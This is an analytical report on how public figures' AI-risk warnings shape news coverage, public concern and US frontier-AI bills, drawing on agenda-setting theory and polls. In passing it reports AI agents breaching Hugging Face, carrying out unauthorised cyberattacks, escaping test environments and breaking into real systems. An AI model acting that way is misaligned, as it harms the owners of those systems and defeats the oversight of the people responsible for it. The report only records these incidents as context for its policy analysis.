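# How individual public figures affect the agenda for AI risk legislation

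## Agendas, salience and the figures who warn about AI

Agenda-setting is the process by which some issues, but not others, come to be seen as needing attention. Political scientists study it because legislators have little time and many problems, so much of what a legislature does depends on which issues it takes up. The risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are a recent case. Since 2023 scientists, company heads, former employees, politicians and entertainers have warned in public that advanced AI could do severe harm, in the extreme case to humanity as a whole. Since 2024 several US state legislatures, and then Congress, have taken up bills on the subject. This report examines how far warnings from public figures, meaning people whose names alone can draw news coverage, influenced the legislatures. These figures work alongside organised advocacy groups, which have staff and money to lobby,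 draft bills, brief lawmakers and spend on elections.

### Three agendas

The media agenda is the set of issues that news outlets cover, the public agenda is the set that people think are important, and the legislative agenda is the set that lawmakers spend time on. An issue can rank high on one and low on another. Its place on the public agenda depends on its salience, which is how important people think it is compared with other issues. Salience differs from worry, since someone may tell a pollster that AI frightens her and still leave it off her list of things the government should deal with.

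The best-known evidence that news coverage affects salience comes from McCombs and Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the two or three main things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks, they coded the political news in the nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that supplied almost all of the town's campaign information. The emphasis on issues in major news items and the voters' judgments of their importance correlated at +0.967. McCombs and Shaw also tested whether voters noticed only the news about their own side. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the voters' priorities matched the news as a whole better than the news about their preferred party.

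In 2023 Musk told Fox News that AI could lead to "civilization destruction", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). His warning would count as persuasion if it convinced viewers that AI is dangerous, and as agenda-setting if it led them to name AI among the country's main problems, whatever they thought of his argument.

McCombs and Shaw wrote that their correlations did not prove the effect. They compared a whole group of voters with a whole body of news, so they could not see whether any one person's priorities changed. Others copied the design, and *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* described the result as "considerable confusion", including over which way the causation runs. Newer work uses more data but has not settled the matter. In *Social Media and Political Agenda Setting*,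 Gilardi, Gessler and colleagues (2021) classified 2.78 million Swiss newspaper articles and more than 200,000 tweets by parties and politicians from 2018 and 2019. They then used vector autoregression, which tests whether past values of one series help to predict later values of another. Media, parties and politicians all influenced one another, and overall none influenced the others more than they influenced it. The exception was the environment, where parties' posts predicted newspaper coverage somewhat better than coverage predicted their posts.

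*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff 2024) applied the same method to AI, using about 4.9 million public tweets, 1,477 tweets from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles from 2017 to 2019. Public attention to AI predicted later attention in Congress, but only when people discussed AI in general or as economic innovation. Discussion of its ethical and social risks did not predict it. Schiff cautions that the method can only hint at causation. The data also end three years before ChatGPT, and Schiff notes that a separate "AI safety" framing has spread since then. Still, the finding ought to lower the expectation that public alarm about AI leads directly to attention from lawmakers.

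### How issues rise and fall

John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* gives the most widely used account of how issues reach the government's agenda. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, summarise it as three largely independent streams: problems competing for attention, proposals that specialists develop, and politics, including elections and the public mood. Policy entrepreneurs are people who invest time and reputation in promoting a particular policy. They can join the three streams during short, occasional periods called policy windows.

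Congress in early December 2026 fits the scheme. The problem was evident in AP's reports of louder warnings and unauthorised cyberattacks by AI models. Proposals included a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. The politics were only partly favourable, as Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January but President Trump opposed anything that might hinder the industry.

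An issue that reaches the agenda may still not become law. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews later revisions of Kingdon's work that split the process in two. In an "agenda window", a problem is linked to a proposal. In a separate "decision window", vetoes, party numbers and bargaining decide whether the proposal passes. A famous scientist can plausibly help with the first, but it is much less obvious what he can do in the second.

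Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why policy barely changes for years and then changes suddenly. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* (2000), they compare the quiet periods to a thermostat, because pressure from one side provokes pressure from the other. During these periods, a small set of insiders controls an area (a "policy monopoly"), protected by a favourable idea of the subject (a "policy image"). Sudden change comes when the process reinforces itself: leaders talk about a problem, the public grows concerned, and leaders talk about it more.

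AI's protective image is of an engine of growth and an asset in the rivalry with China, but this was never its only image. In Schiff's data, members of Congress tweeted about AI's ethical side almost as often as about innovation (413 messages against 417). In autumn 2026 the heads of the AI companies, who had most to gain from the favourable image, were publicly undermining it, which was new. Baumgartner and Jones also stress the venue, the institution where a decision is made. They point out that the states led on welfare reform, and a state AI bill is likewise a change of venue when Congress does not act.

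Sometimes an event puts an issue on the agenda. Thomas Birkland, quoted by Petridou, Sparf and colleagues in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects an identifiable place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. The breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is an obvious candidate. A speech or an open letter is not, because it harms nobody, but a public figure can say what an event means. That matters because, as Signé reports of Birkland's work, events do not open policy windows by themselves, and much depends on whether organised groups are ready to use them.

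Attention then tends to fall away. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, called this the issue-attention cycle, in which a problem "suddenly leaps into prominence", stays there briefly and fades while still largely unresolved. His five stages are a pre-problem state, alarmed discovery, realisation of the cost of progress, gradual decline of interest, and a post-problem state. If AI risk followed this pattern, the alarm of late 2026 would weaken as voters and lawmakers realised that slower AI development might reduce investment or make it harder to compete with China.

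Downs offered the cycle as an impression. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested it on 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Most policy areas had a clear peak decade, but in the five areas with enough data before and after the peak, activity averaged 66 per cent higher afterwards. So a surge of attention can have a lasting effect if the government uses it to set up an organisation that outlives it. Their measure counts agencies and bureaus created, replaced or abolished, but doesn't assess how well any of them worked.

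### The figures who warn

Public figures differ in what gives them standing.

- Scientists, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneered the methods they now warn about.
- Company heads, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, know and control the products, though critics suspect some of them of seeking rules that suit their own firms (regulatory capture).
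- Former insiders, such as Jonathan Richard Schwartz and Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind, have seen the work at first hand and no longer answer to the employer.
- Politicians, such as Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, can turn a warning into a bill themselves.
- Entertainers bring an audience and no claim to technical knowledge.

Most of the scientists fit the role Signé calls a "problem broker", a person who gets others to see a public problem without proposing the solution. Sanders is a policy entrepreneur, since he has a text to promote. Company heads are the hardest to classify. Signé cites work by Khanal and colleagues that describes large technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs", which highlight some problems over others and also pay for lobbying and research. When Altman or Amodei calls for regulation, his reputation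 and his company's lobbying reach the same lawmakers, and an outsider can seldom tell which had the effect.

### From bill to law

After a member of the US Congress introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to a committee, whose chair largely decides whether it gets a hearing. If the committee proceeds, its members amend the text in a markup session and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Leaders must then schedule a floor vote, and in the Senate most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. The other chamber has to pass the same text. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Most bills die in committee without a vote, and any that have not passed lapse when the two-year Congress ends. State bills follow much the same course, with a governor signing or vetoing them.

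The Sanders and Casar bill had to compete for attention from the start. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. Each went to a committee, and neither has become law. House bills are numbered in sequence from the start of each Congress, so more than ten thousand others were also competing for members' attention. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders has said he will reintroduce the bill when the new Congress convenes in January. Well-known sponsors face the same obstacles later in the process. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported on 15 September that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal,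 a Democrat from Connecticut, were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill.

A frontier AI bill puts safety duties on developers of the most capable AI models. The Sanders and Casar bill is at the strict end of this category. The House version generally covers any system trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a figure used as a proxy for capability, which a proposed secretary of AI would revise each year. Developers would have to stop training such systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. Milder frontier bills ask developers to publish safety plans or report incidents. Bills on deepfakes or hiring software are not frontier bills. Neither is the moratorium on new AI data centres that Sanders and other lawmakers proposed earlier in 2026, because it would restrict construction without regulating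 how developers test or control models.

### The attribution problem

A warning, an incident, a new model and a lobbying campaign often arrive within the same few weeks, and any of them could have influenced a bill that follows. On 23 September 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) covered both the new bill and an appeal by technology company heads to the United Nations. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) set the bill against calls for a pause from both industry and government. By 4 December, a single AP article was describing cyberattacks by AI models, warnings from advocates and executives, hearings over Nvidia's chips and China, and the coming change of control in Congress.

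An individual deserves credit for a change only if some evidence would have looked different without them, however well they are remembered. Petridou and colleagues note that scholars often treat individual agency as a residual, using it to explain a change only when structural causes cannot.

The order of events is the easiest evidence to get, and it can rule out some claims, but it proves few. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September 2026 that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Amodei published his widely discussed essay calling for the industry to pace its development on 12 September, so the essay cannot have started that bill. It could still have won the bill support, and his earlier warnings, including a remark in 2025 that he saw a one in four chance of AI going "really, really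 badly", may have helped to prepare the ground. Lawmakers may also act in anticipation of a warning they know is coming.

It also helps to know whether the bill's text existed before the warning. In Kingdon's account, solutions often exist before the problems they become attached to, and Petridou and colleagues say that to succeed, policy entrepreneurs must have their preferred solution ready before they draw attention to the problem. If a draft already existed, the figure may have brought it forward or sped it up, but somebody else decided what it would require. The case for influence on the content is much stronger when a bill repeats a figure's own proposal and no earlier draft contains it.

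In a Senate speech calling AI an emergency, Sanders quoted Hinton and Bengio and named Schwartz, Turner, Amodei, Altman, Musk and OpenAI's Greg Brockman (UA.News, *US Senator Sanders calls AI an emergency*). The speech is good evidence of which names he thought would persuade colleagues, but weak evidence that they persuaded him, because politicians cite authorities who agree with them and he had already introduced his bill. Signé, discussing Schiff's results, raises the same possibility about public opinion, that policymakers may attend to the signals that match their existing priorities. Stronger evidence would come from a lawmaker who changed position and named the person responsible, especially if the admission hurt him politically.

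The closest thing to an experiment is a comparison with places or times without the warning, which is hard to arrange for AI. Hinton's warnings reached every US state at once, so they cannot explain why one legislature acted and another did not. But differences between states can show what a warning needs to work, such as a willing sponsor or an organised group. Comparisons over time are more informative. Musk was warning of civilisational destruction in 2023 and Amodei gave his one-in-four estimate in 2025, yet the Sanders and Casar bill came only in September 2026, after a summer of incidents. Warnings that change little from year to year cannot by themselves explain the bill's timing.

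## Which speakers get news coverage, and why

Between 2024 and 2026, three researchers left AI companies over safety and gave their reasons on X, drawing very different amounts of attention. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, left in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and reached about 1 million views in 48 hours. Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic after four months there, on 8 September 2026, and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". Two days later, Newton's *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026) put his view count at 159 million.

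A view means only that a post appeared on a screen, so the number of people who read Coxon was smaller than the view count. Views also don't measure news coverage, although journalists included Coxon's count in their stories. Still, comparing speakers' view counts casts doubt on the idea that the best-qualified speaker gets the most attention.

### What makes a warning reportable

Journalists need a reason to quote one person's opinion of AI over another's, and credentials are an obvious reason. In 2023 more than five dozen reporters and editors at TIME magazine narrowed a few hundred candidates to a list of the 100 most influential people in AI. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) counted 43 chief executives, founders and co-founders on the list, while academics made up 19 per cent. TIME chose people for influence and variety, so the list doesn't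 show who gets quoted, but it is a fair guide to whom editors think readers should know. It favours people who run organisations over people who study the technology.

Geoffrey Hinton already had the academic credentials, but his opinion became news when he left Google in May 2023. He left so that he could speak freely, and told *The New York Times* that he had once thought general AI was decades away and no longer did. A resignation has a date, an employer and an implied conflict, which make it easier to report than a professor's change of mind. In October 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics, which gave him a title that needs no explanation. The prize was for his early work on neural networks and has no bearing on whether his forecasts are right, but news coverage now tends to put the title first. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) introduces him as the "Nobel-winning"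 godfather of AI. Lichtenberg calls him a Nobel laureate even when describing his exit from Google, 17 months before the prize.

A warning also gains credibility when the speaker gives something up to make it. Newton argues that critics who suspect AI companies of regulatory capture can also reasonably accuse them of marketing and shifting blame. The day after he resigned, Coxon answered the charge of marketing in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying he had left two months before his equity vested and had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". A commentary in Fortune (2026) named this as the main thing to like about his post. The sacrifice was real but smaller than some headlines implied, because he did not yet own the shares he gave up.

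The Axios headline called Jacob Coxon a whistleblower, which is generous because he had no misconduct to expose. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, as Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* recounts. He worried that pressure to win the race would lead companies to cut corners. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (2026) notes that he admitted he was revealing no secrets.

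The story became much bigger when a current Anthropic employee backed Coxon's warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Axios judged that his reply made the warning "vastly more explosive", and reported that other people saw it as a blunder or as fear marketing weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Coxon had just disclaimed the financial motive that people could see in Hubinger. It is fairly rare for current employees to confirm such warnings. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the newsletter writer thezvi observes that interviews about extinction risk tend to come from former employees, because company culture, and sometimes a lack of permission, keeps current ones quiet. This helps to explain why so many warnings come with a resignation.

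### Numbers, deadlines and certainty

Of the phrases in Coxon's thread, outlets most readily repeated one with a deadline, that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Percentages are just as easy to repeat. Axios led its account of the debate with odds of 10 and 20 per cent, and listed estimates by Hinton (10 to 20 per cent), Elon Musk (as high as 20 per cent) and Hubinger (more than 10 per cent within a decade).

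Risk estimates tend to lose their conditions as they spread. According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), Hubinger's estimate applied if there was no stronger regulation or coordinated slowdown, and Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, gave 70 per cent under the same condition. Axios and Lichtenberg both reported Hubinger's figure without the condition. Readers of only those two accounts would take it as a forecast, when it was closer to an argument for regulation. Axios adds that people inside a laboratory can use "10 per cent" as shorthand for great uncertainty, whereas the public hears something like the failure rate of an aircraft.

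Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of a small non-profit called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew news coverage in March 2023 without a prize, a large company behind him or a percentage estimate of the risk. That month he wrote in TIME that the six-month pause proposed in an open letter was far too weak. He predicted that if somebody built a superhuman AI under current conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He called for a treaty to halt large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, which governments would enforce by bombing data centres if necessary. Within days a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about the prediction at a briefing. The prediction got this attention because it was blunt and appeared in TIME, but the reporter's question was about everybody dying, and the proposed treaty got much less attention.

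He and Nate Soares, the institute's president, were just as blunt in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A book gets reviews and interviews when it comes out, and people can still find it later. thezvi credits this one with convincing Greg Casar, sponsor of the House bill to ban superintelligence, before the Hugging Face breach and Coxon's resignation. If that is right, a warning can matter by persuading a single reader, an effect that a count of news stories would miss.

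### How one story becomes many

Coxon's warning spread through the press as well as on X. Gizmodo reports that he gave *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted, and interviews with Wired and Time followed within days. His Wikipedia article appeared the day after he resigned, based on coverage that was hours old.

Much of this coverage came from a few original reports. Huamani (2026) wrote the Associated Press story that Fortune carried on 10 September, and PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), published the previous afternoon, opens with the same sentence. Mint, an Indian newspaper, retold the Axios interview. Axios itself ran at least three stories on 9 September. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) covered the warning, and two others covered the extinction odds and Coxon's equity. Article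 counts used to measure the media agenda are therefore likely to overstate how many newsrooms independently judged a warning important, although the repeated stories still reach readers.

### Why this resignation and not the earlier ones

Leike and Hinton both had the credentials and had broken with their employers, so something besides the speaker must explain why Coxon reached so many more people. When Wired asked why his statement had broken through, Coxon said it was "basically a question of timing" and pointed to recent cases of AI systems escaping their test environments. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) argues that the public was less receptive to the earlier warnings, and that the Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's mathematical results had changed this by September. He adds that fear spread because it is the simplest story to tell.

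Lichtenberg puts more weight on data centres. When Hinton resigned, ChatGPT was five months old and there was no public backlash yet. By September 2026 majorities opposed new data centres near their homes, largely for reasons unconnected with extinction, and an audience already hostile to the industry was more willing to believe the worst of it. Sharma's resignation doesn't fit this explanation well, because his post got only about a million views even though he resigned in February 2026, just as opinion on data centres was turning. By September the backlash had grown, but so had the list of incidents, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of its models breaking into real systems the week Coxon resigned. This sequence fits Coxon's own explanation somewhat better than Lichtenberg's, though two resignations are weak evidence for choosing between them.

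Lichtenberg also offers a possible explanation from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In an "availability cascade", a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it, and each repetition prompts more. In the related "information cascade", people who see many others endorse a belief rationally stop relying on their own judgment and copy the group. Something trivial can start a cascade, such as which accounts shared a post in its first hour. Cascades can amplify false claims as easily as true ones, so Coxon's larger audience is no evidence that he was more right than Sharma. It is also only weak evidence that he was more persuasive, because part of the difference may be luck.

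### Which AI risks get space

Coxon's week was exceptional, and research on ordinary coverage finds that extinction takes up a small part of it. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected English-language articles on AI from January 2022 to October 2024 through GDELT, a database of online news. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to find the articles that described an effect of AI and to summarise each harm. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries into categories by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest. The final set had 16,312 articles from 157 outlets in 27 countries, each reporting at least one harm.

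| Type of risk | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, deception, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual or violent material, weapons information | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
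| Environmental | Energy and water use, emissions | 1.9% |

One article can report several risks, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. The figures are approximate. GPT-4o scored 0.60 against the hand-sorted sample, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and the researchers could not retrieve about three-quarters of the articles they had identified because of paywalls and missing pages. But the gap between 51 and 7 per cent is too wide for these problems to explain. Although the period includes Yudkowsky's essay and Hinton's departure, most reporting on the harms of AI was about jobs, fakes and privacy. Because the study pools nearly three years, it cannot show whether either man caused a temporary rise. It also provides no evidence about 2026.

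Coverage varied somewhat by region and country. Existential risks appeared in 9.0 per cent of the European articles and were least common in Africa. In a companion study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) sorted 12,385 articles from six countries using a different list of categories, on which GPT-4o did much better (0.90). South African outlets reported socioeconomic and environmental harms in 44.6 per cent of articles, compared with 37.3 per cent in the United States and 25.1 per cent in Israel. Deliberate misuse of AI appeared in 31.1 per cent of American articles, the lowest share of the six countries.

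Outlets' politics also affected their coverage, in ways that a simple count can hide. In the 27-country study, outlets on the right reported existential risks slightly more often than those on the left (9.1 against 6.8 per cent), but so small a gap may reflect the weak sorting. The companion study's US sample of 7,893 articles from 69 outlets shows clearer differences in content. Outlets on the right covered misuse most often, in 43.1 per cent of their articles, and in many of these they accused governments or companies of using AI to push left-wing views. Outlets on the left covered misuse in 36.2 per cent, and wrote about far-right content and false claims of voter fraud. On failures of AI systems, left-leaning outlets wrote about crude guardrails that users could easily break, while right-leaning outlets wrote about catastrophe and loss of control. This suggests that warnings about extinction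 already had an audience on the American right before 2025, as did the quite different complaint that AI was being used to push left-wing views. However, right-biased outlets supplied under 6 per cent of the US articles, so the finding rests on fewer than 500 pieces.

### Fame from another field

Musk's 2017 warning about AI is the clearest case of one that made news because of who gave it. That July he told a meeting of US governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and that governments should regulate it before a disaster. He was famous for electric cars and rockets, though he had also co-founded OpenAI. Outlets around the world reported the speech even though it offered no new evidence and did not respond to any incident. Governors sign state laws, yet the states' frontier AI bills came seven years later. Coverage and direct access to governors were not enough to produce such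 bills in 2017, when there was no ChatGPT, no draft bill and no breach to point to.

Thrall and colleagues, in *Star Power* (2008), tested the common belief that celebrities help advocacy groups make the news. They found that many celebrities took up causes but seldom brought them much sustained coverage in the mainstream press. They argued that celebrities were more useful for reaching sympathetic audiences through entertainment and niche media. The study dates from the early years of social media, and famous people can now reach millions without journalists, which might strengthen the effect or only speed it up.

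Entertainers have so far had small parts in the coverage of AI risk. Gizmodo's article about Coxon mentions that his posts frightened the singer Sheryl Crow, but only to show how far his warning had spread. Speakers don't need to be famous already to get coverage. Coxon's posts made him famous, and outlets then covered him as they would a celebrity.

### Coverage of the person, and how quickly it fades

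That kind of coverage made it easier to learn about Coxon than about what he wanted done. Within a week of his resignation, readers could learn that he had posted from a park bench in San Francisco, what he had worked on at OpenAI, how Wikipedia had judged him notable and what job he might take next. He called for more coordination between companies and perhaps a temporary pause in improving models, according to Mint, and his main appeal was to other researchers. Fortune wrote that the post was less valuable than it could have been, and noted that other people were the ones urging the public to call their legislators. Journalists can hardly be blamed for not covering a legislative proposal, since he had not made one.

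WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* opened with a resignation and Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September, then described five federal bills or planned bills. Members of Congress had introduced two of them in July, and Sanders and Casar had announced theirs on 3 September. The resignation wasn't tied to any bill, but coverage of it still led readers to proposals that other people had already written. Drawing attention to such proposals is probably the most useful thing that coverage of an individual can do for legislation, and it requires a reporter willing to write about more than the individual.

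In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) accuses the press of telling the public that software had become as aware as a human and was about to kill everybody, and of letting the industry stir up panic while rushed uses of AI caused other kinds of harm. The first charge doesn't fit the Axios reporting, which attributed predictions about future systems to named researchers. The second is harder to dismiss, because the corpus studies found little coverage of environmental harm, for example, even before extinction dominated a news cycle.

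Coxon's post drew most of its views quickly. It had over 115 million on 9 September and 159 million on the 10th. The count was 169 million by the 13th, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), so the last three days added only about 6 per cent of the total. News coverage lasted longer, partly because other people kept giving reporters new occasions for stories, including Amodei's essay and another resignation, by Robert O'Callahan of Google. After the stories stop, mostly the speaker's name and estimate stay in use. Lichtenberg still referred to Hinton's exit more than three years later, and Axios still quoted Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent when somebody else made the news.

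## From news coverage to public concern

In September 2026, the month Jacob Coxon resigned and Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled Americans about AI. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

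PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that in November's midterm elections, about 4 in 10 voters chose the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy. That left about 3 in 10 for all other issues combined, including AI.

Both results can be true of the same people, because the September poll measured concern and the November poll measured salience.

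### Concern is high and salience is low

Since the first wave of warnings about AI risk, large majorities of Americans have expressed concern when pollsters ask about it directly. In July 2023, two months after Geoffrey Hinton left Google, YouGov polled 1,001 Americans for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 72 per cent wanted AI development to slow down and 86 per cent believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. Three in four Democrats and the same share of Republicans thought it could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2026) reported that in May 2026, 40 per cent of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37 per cent called it very urgent.

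The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, found that just under two-thirds of American adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove AI safe. In polls like this, the pollster has already put AI in people's minds and asks them to give up nothing in return. Few people would say they opposed proof of safety, so the result doesn't show how many would still support a pause that reduced jobs or investment.

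AI ranks lower when people must choose between issues. Xu, Tang and Smedley's *The Receipts* (2026) reports a poll of 3,000 midterm voters for Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, which asked each voter to pick the five issues that mattered most to their vote for Congress. Inflation came first with 60 per cent, followed by jobs and the economy (39), healthcare (34), Social Security and Medicare (33), corruption (33) and immigration (30). AI was not among these leading issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that an AP-NORC survey before the election also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI.

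The same gap appears outside the United States. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey that the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI, ran in June 2025 with about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. American research from 2019 had also found that the public gave AI's risks low priority. By 2025, ChatGPT and well-publicised warnings had therefore changed AI's place in the news far more than its place among people's priorities.

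Low salience is a political disadvantage for anyone who wants a law. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research finding that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on issues to which the public gives little weight. A legislator can disappoint 8 in 10 voters on AI and lose few of them if those voters choose candidates based on grocery prices.

### The trend since 2023

Polls can show a trend in concern about AI only if they repeat the same question. In 2023, 72 per cent of respondents wanted AI slowed down, and in September 2026, 64 per cent thought it was developing too fast. Different pollsters asked these questions in different words, so the eight-point gap is not evidence that concern fell.

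The most useful series comes from the Pew Research Center, which has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said yes was 37 per cent in 2021, 38 per cent in 2022, 52 per cent in August 2023 and 50 per cent in June 2025. The 2023 jump came less than a year after ChatGPT's release and coincided with the first open letters and Hinton's departure, so the survey results cannot separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the product. The period from August 2023 to June 2025 is more informative, because prominent people kept warning about AI and the share did not rise.

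Other polls found that public concern had moved in different directions. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, reported that the share of voters who say AI makes them feel worried had fallen over three years to around 4 in 10. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), based on 2,036 interviews, found that both positive feelings and concern had increased since its previous report, with the new concern mostly about jobs and education. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that Americans had grown more concerned about AI's effect on the environment over the year to September 2026.

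These results could be reconciled if people lose some of their general unease about AI and develop more specific complaints as they use it more. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the heaviest users were the most optimistic. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, at the University of Pennsylvania, found in early 2026 that 34 per cent of heavy users expected AI's impact to be negative, compared with 46 per cent of people who did not use it. But people who like AI are more likely to use it, so these figures cannot show that using AI changes people's views.

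There is little sign of a jump in concern after Coxon's resignation. In a poll on 9 to 11 May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast. The AP-NORC figure of 64 per cent came four months later, after the Hugging Face breach and in the month of Coxon's thread. The pollsters' methods may account for the difference, so the lower figure does not show that concern fell. But if many people had become newly worried, the September figure should have been well above May's. Coxon's post probably reached mainly people who already agreed with him, and gave them something to talk about.

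A claim also circulates that the Seismic Foundation found a much larger change, with public concern about losing control of AI falling from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. If that were true, it would be strong evidence that extinction warnings tire audiences or even put them off.

The foundation's own survey does not support the claim. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) covers more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe, and Trippenbach and colleagues date the fieldwork to June 2025. One round of interviews cannot measure a two-year fall, so at least one of the two figures must come from somewhere else. A paper by Trippenbach and Isabella Scala, who work for the foundation, puts concern about loss of control at around 60 per cent and "holding steady", citing this survey and a British government survey from 2023. The claim circulates without the wording of either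 question. It may compare a question about whether people were concerned with one that made them choose their main worries, which would produce a large fall with no change of opinion. Without the wording of both questions, the figures are not reliable evidence of a trend.

### Extinction or nearer harms

Advocates of AI regulation disagree about whether to talk to the public about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues argue against it for three psychological reasons. People defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing the message. They underestimate exponential growth, so the idea of AI improving itself quickly sounds unrealistic. They also remember and act on information that relates to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the 2023 open letters and the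 international summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" rose only in late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents blamed ChatGPT.

A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested which messages might lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. It used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything as important.

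Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, whose scores varied least from one message to another. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk scored lowest overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although 18 to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of six.

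The test has serious limits. It ranks messages against each other and had no control group that read nothing, so even the last-placed theme could have raised concern. It also measures what people found compelling, which may differ from what they would do. In the focus groups, people worried about their jobs but seldom saw this as a political matter, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. This is a problem for a strategy that puts jobs first. The paper's conclusion also suits the campaign strategy of the organisation that employs two of its four authors.

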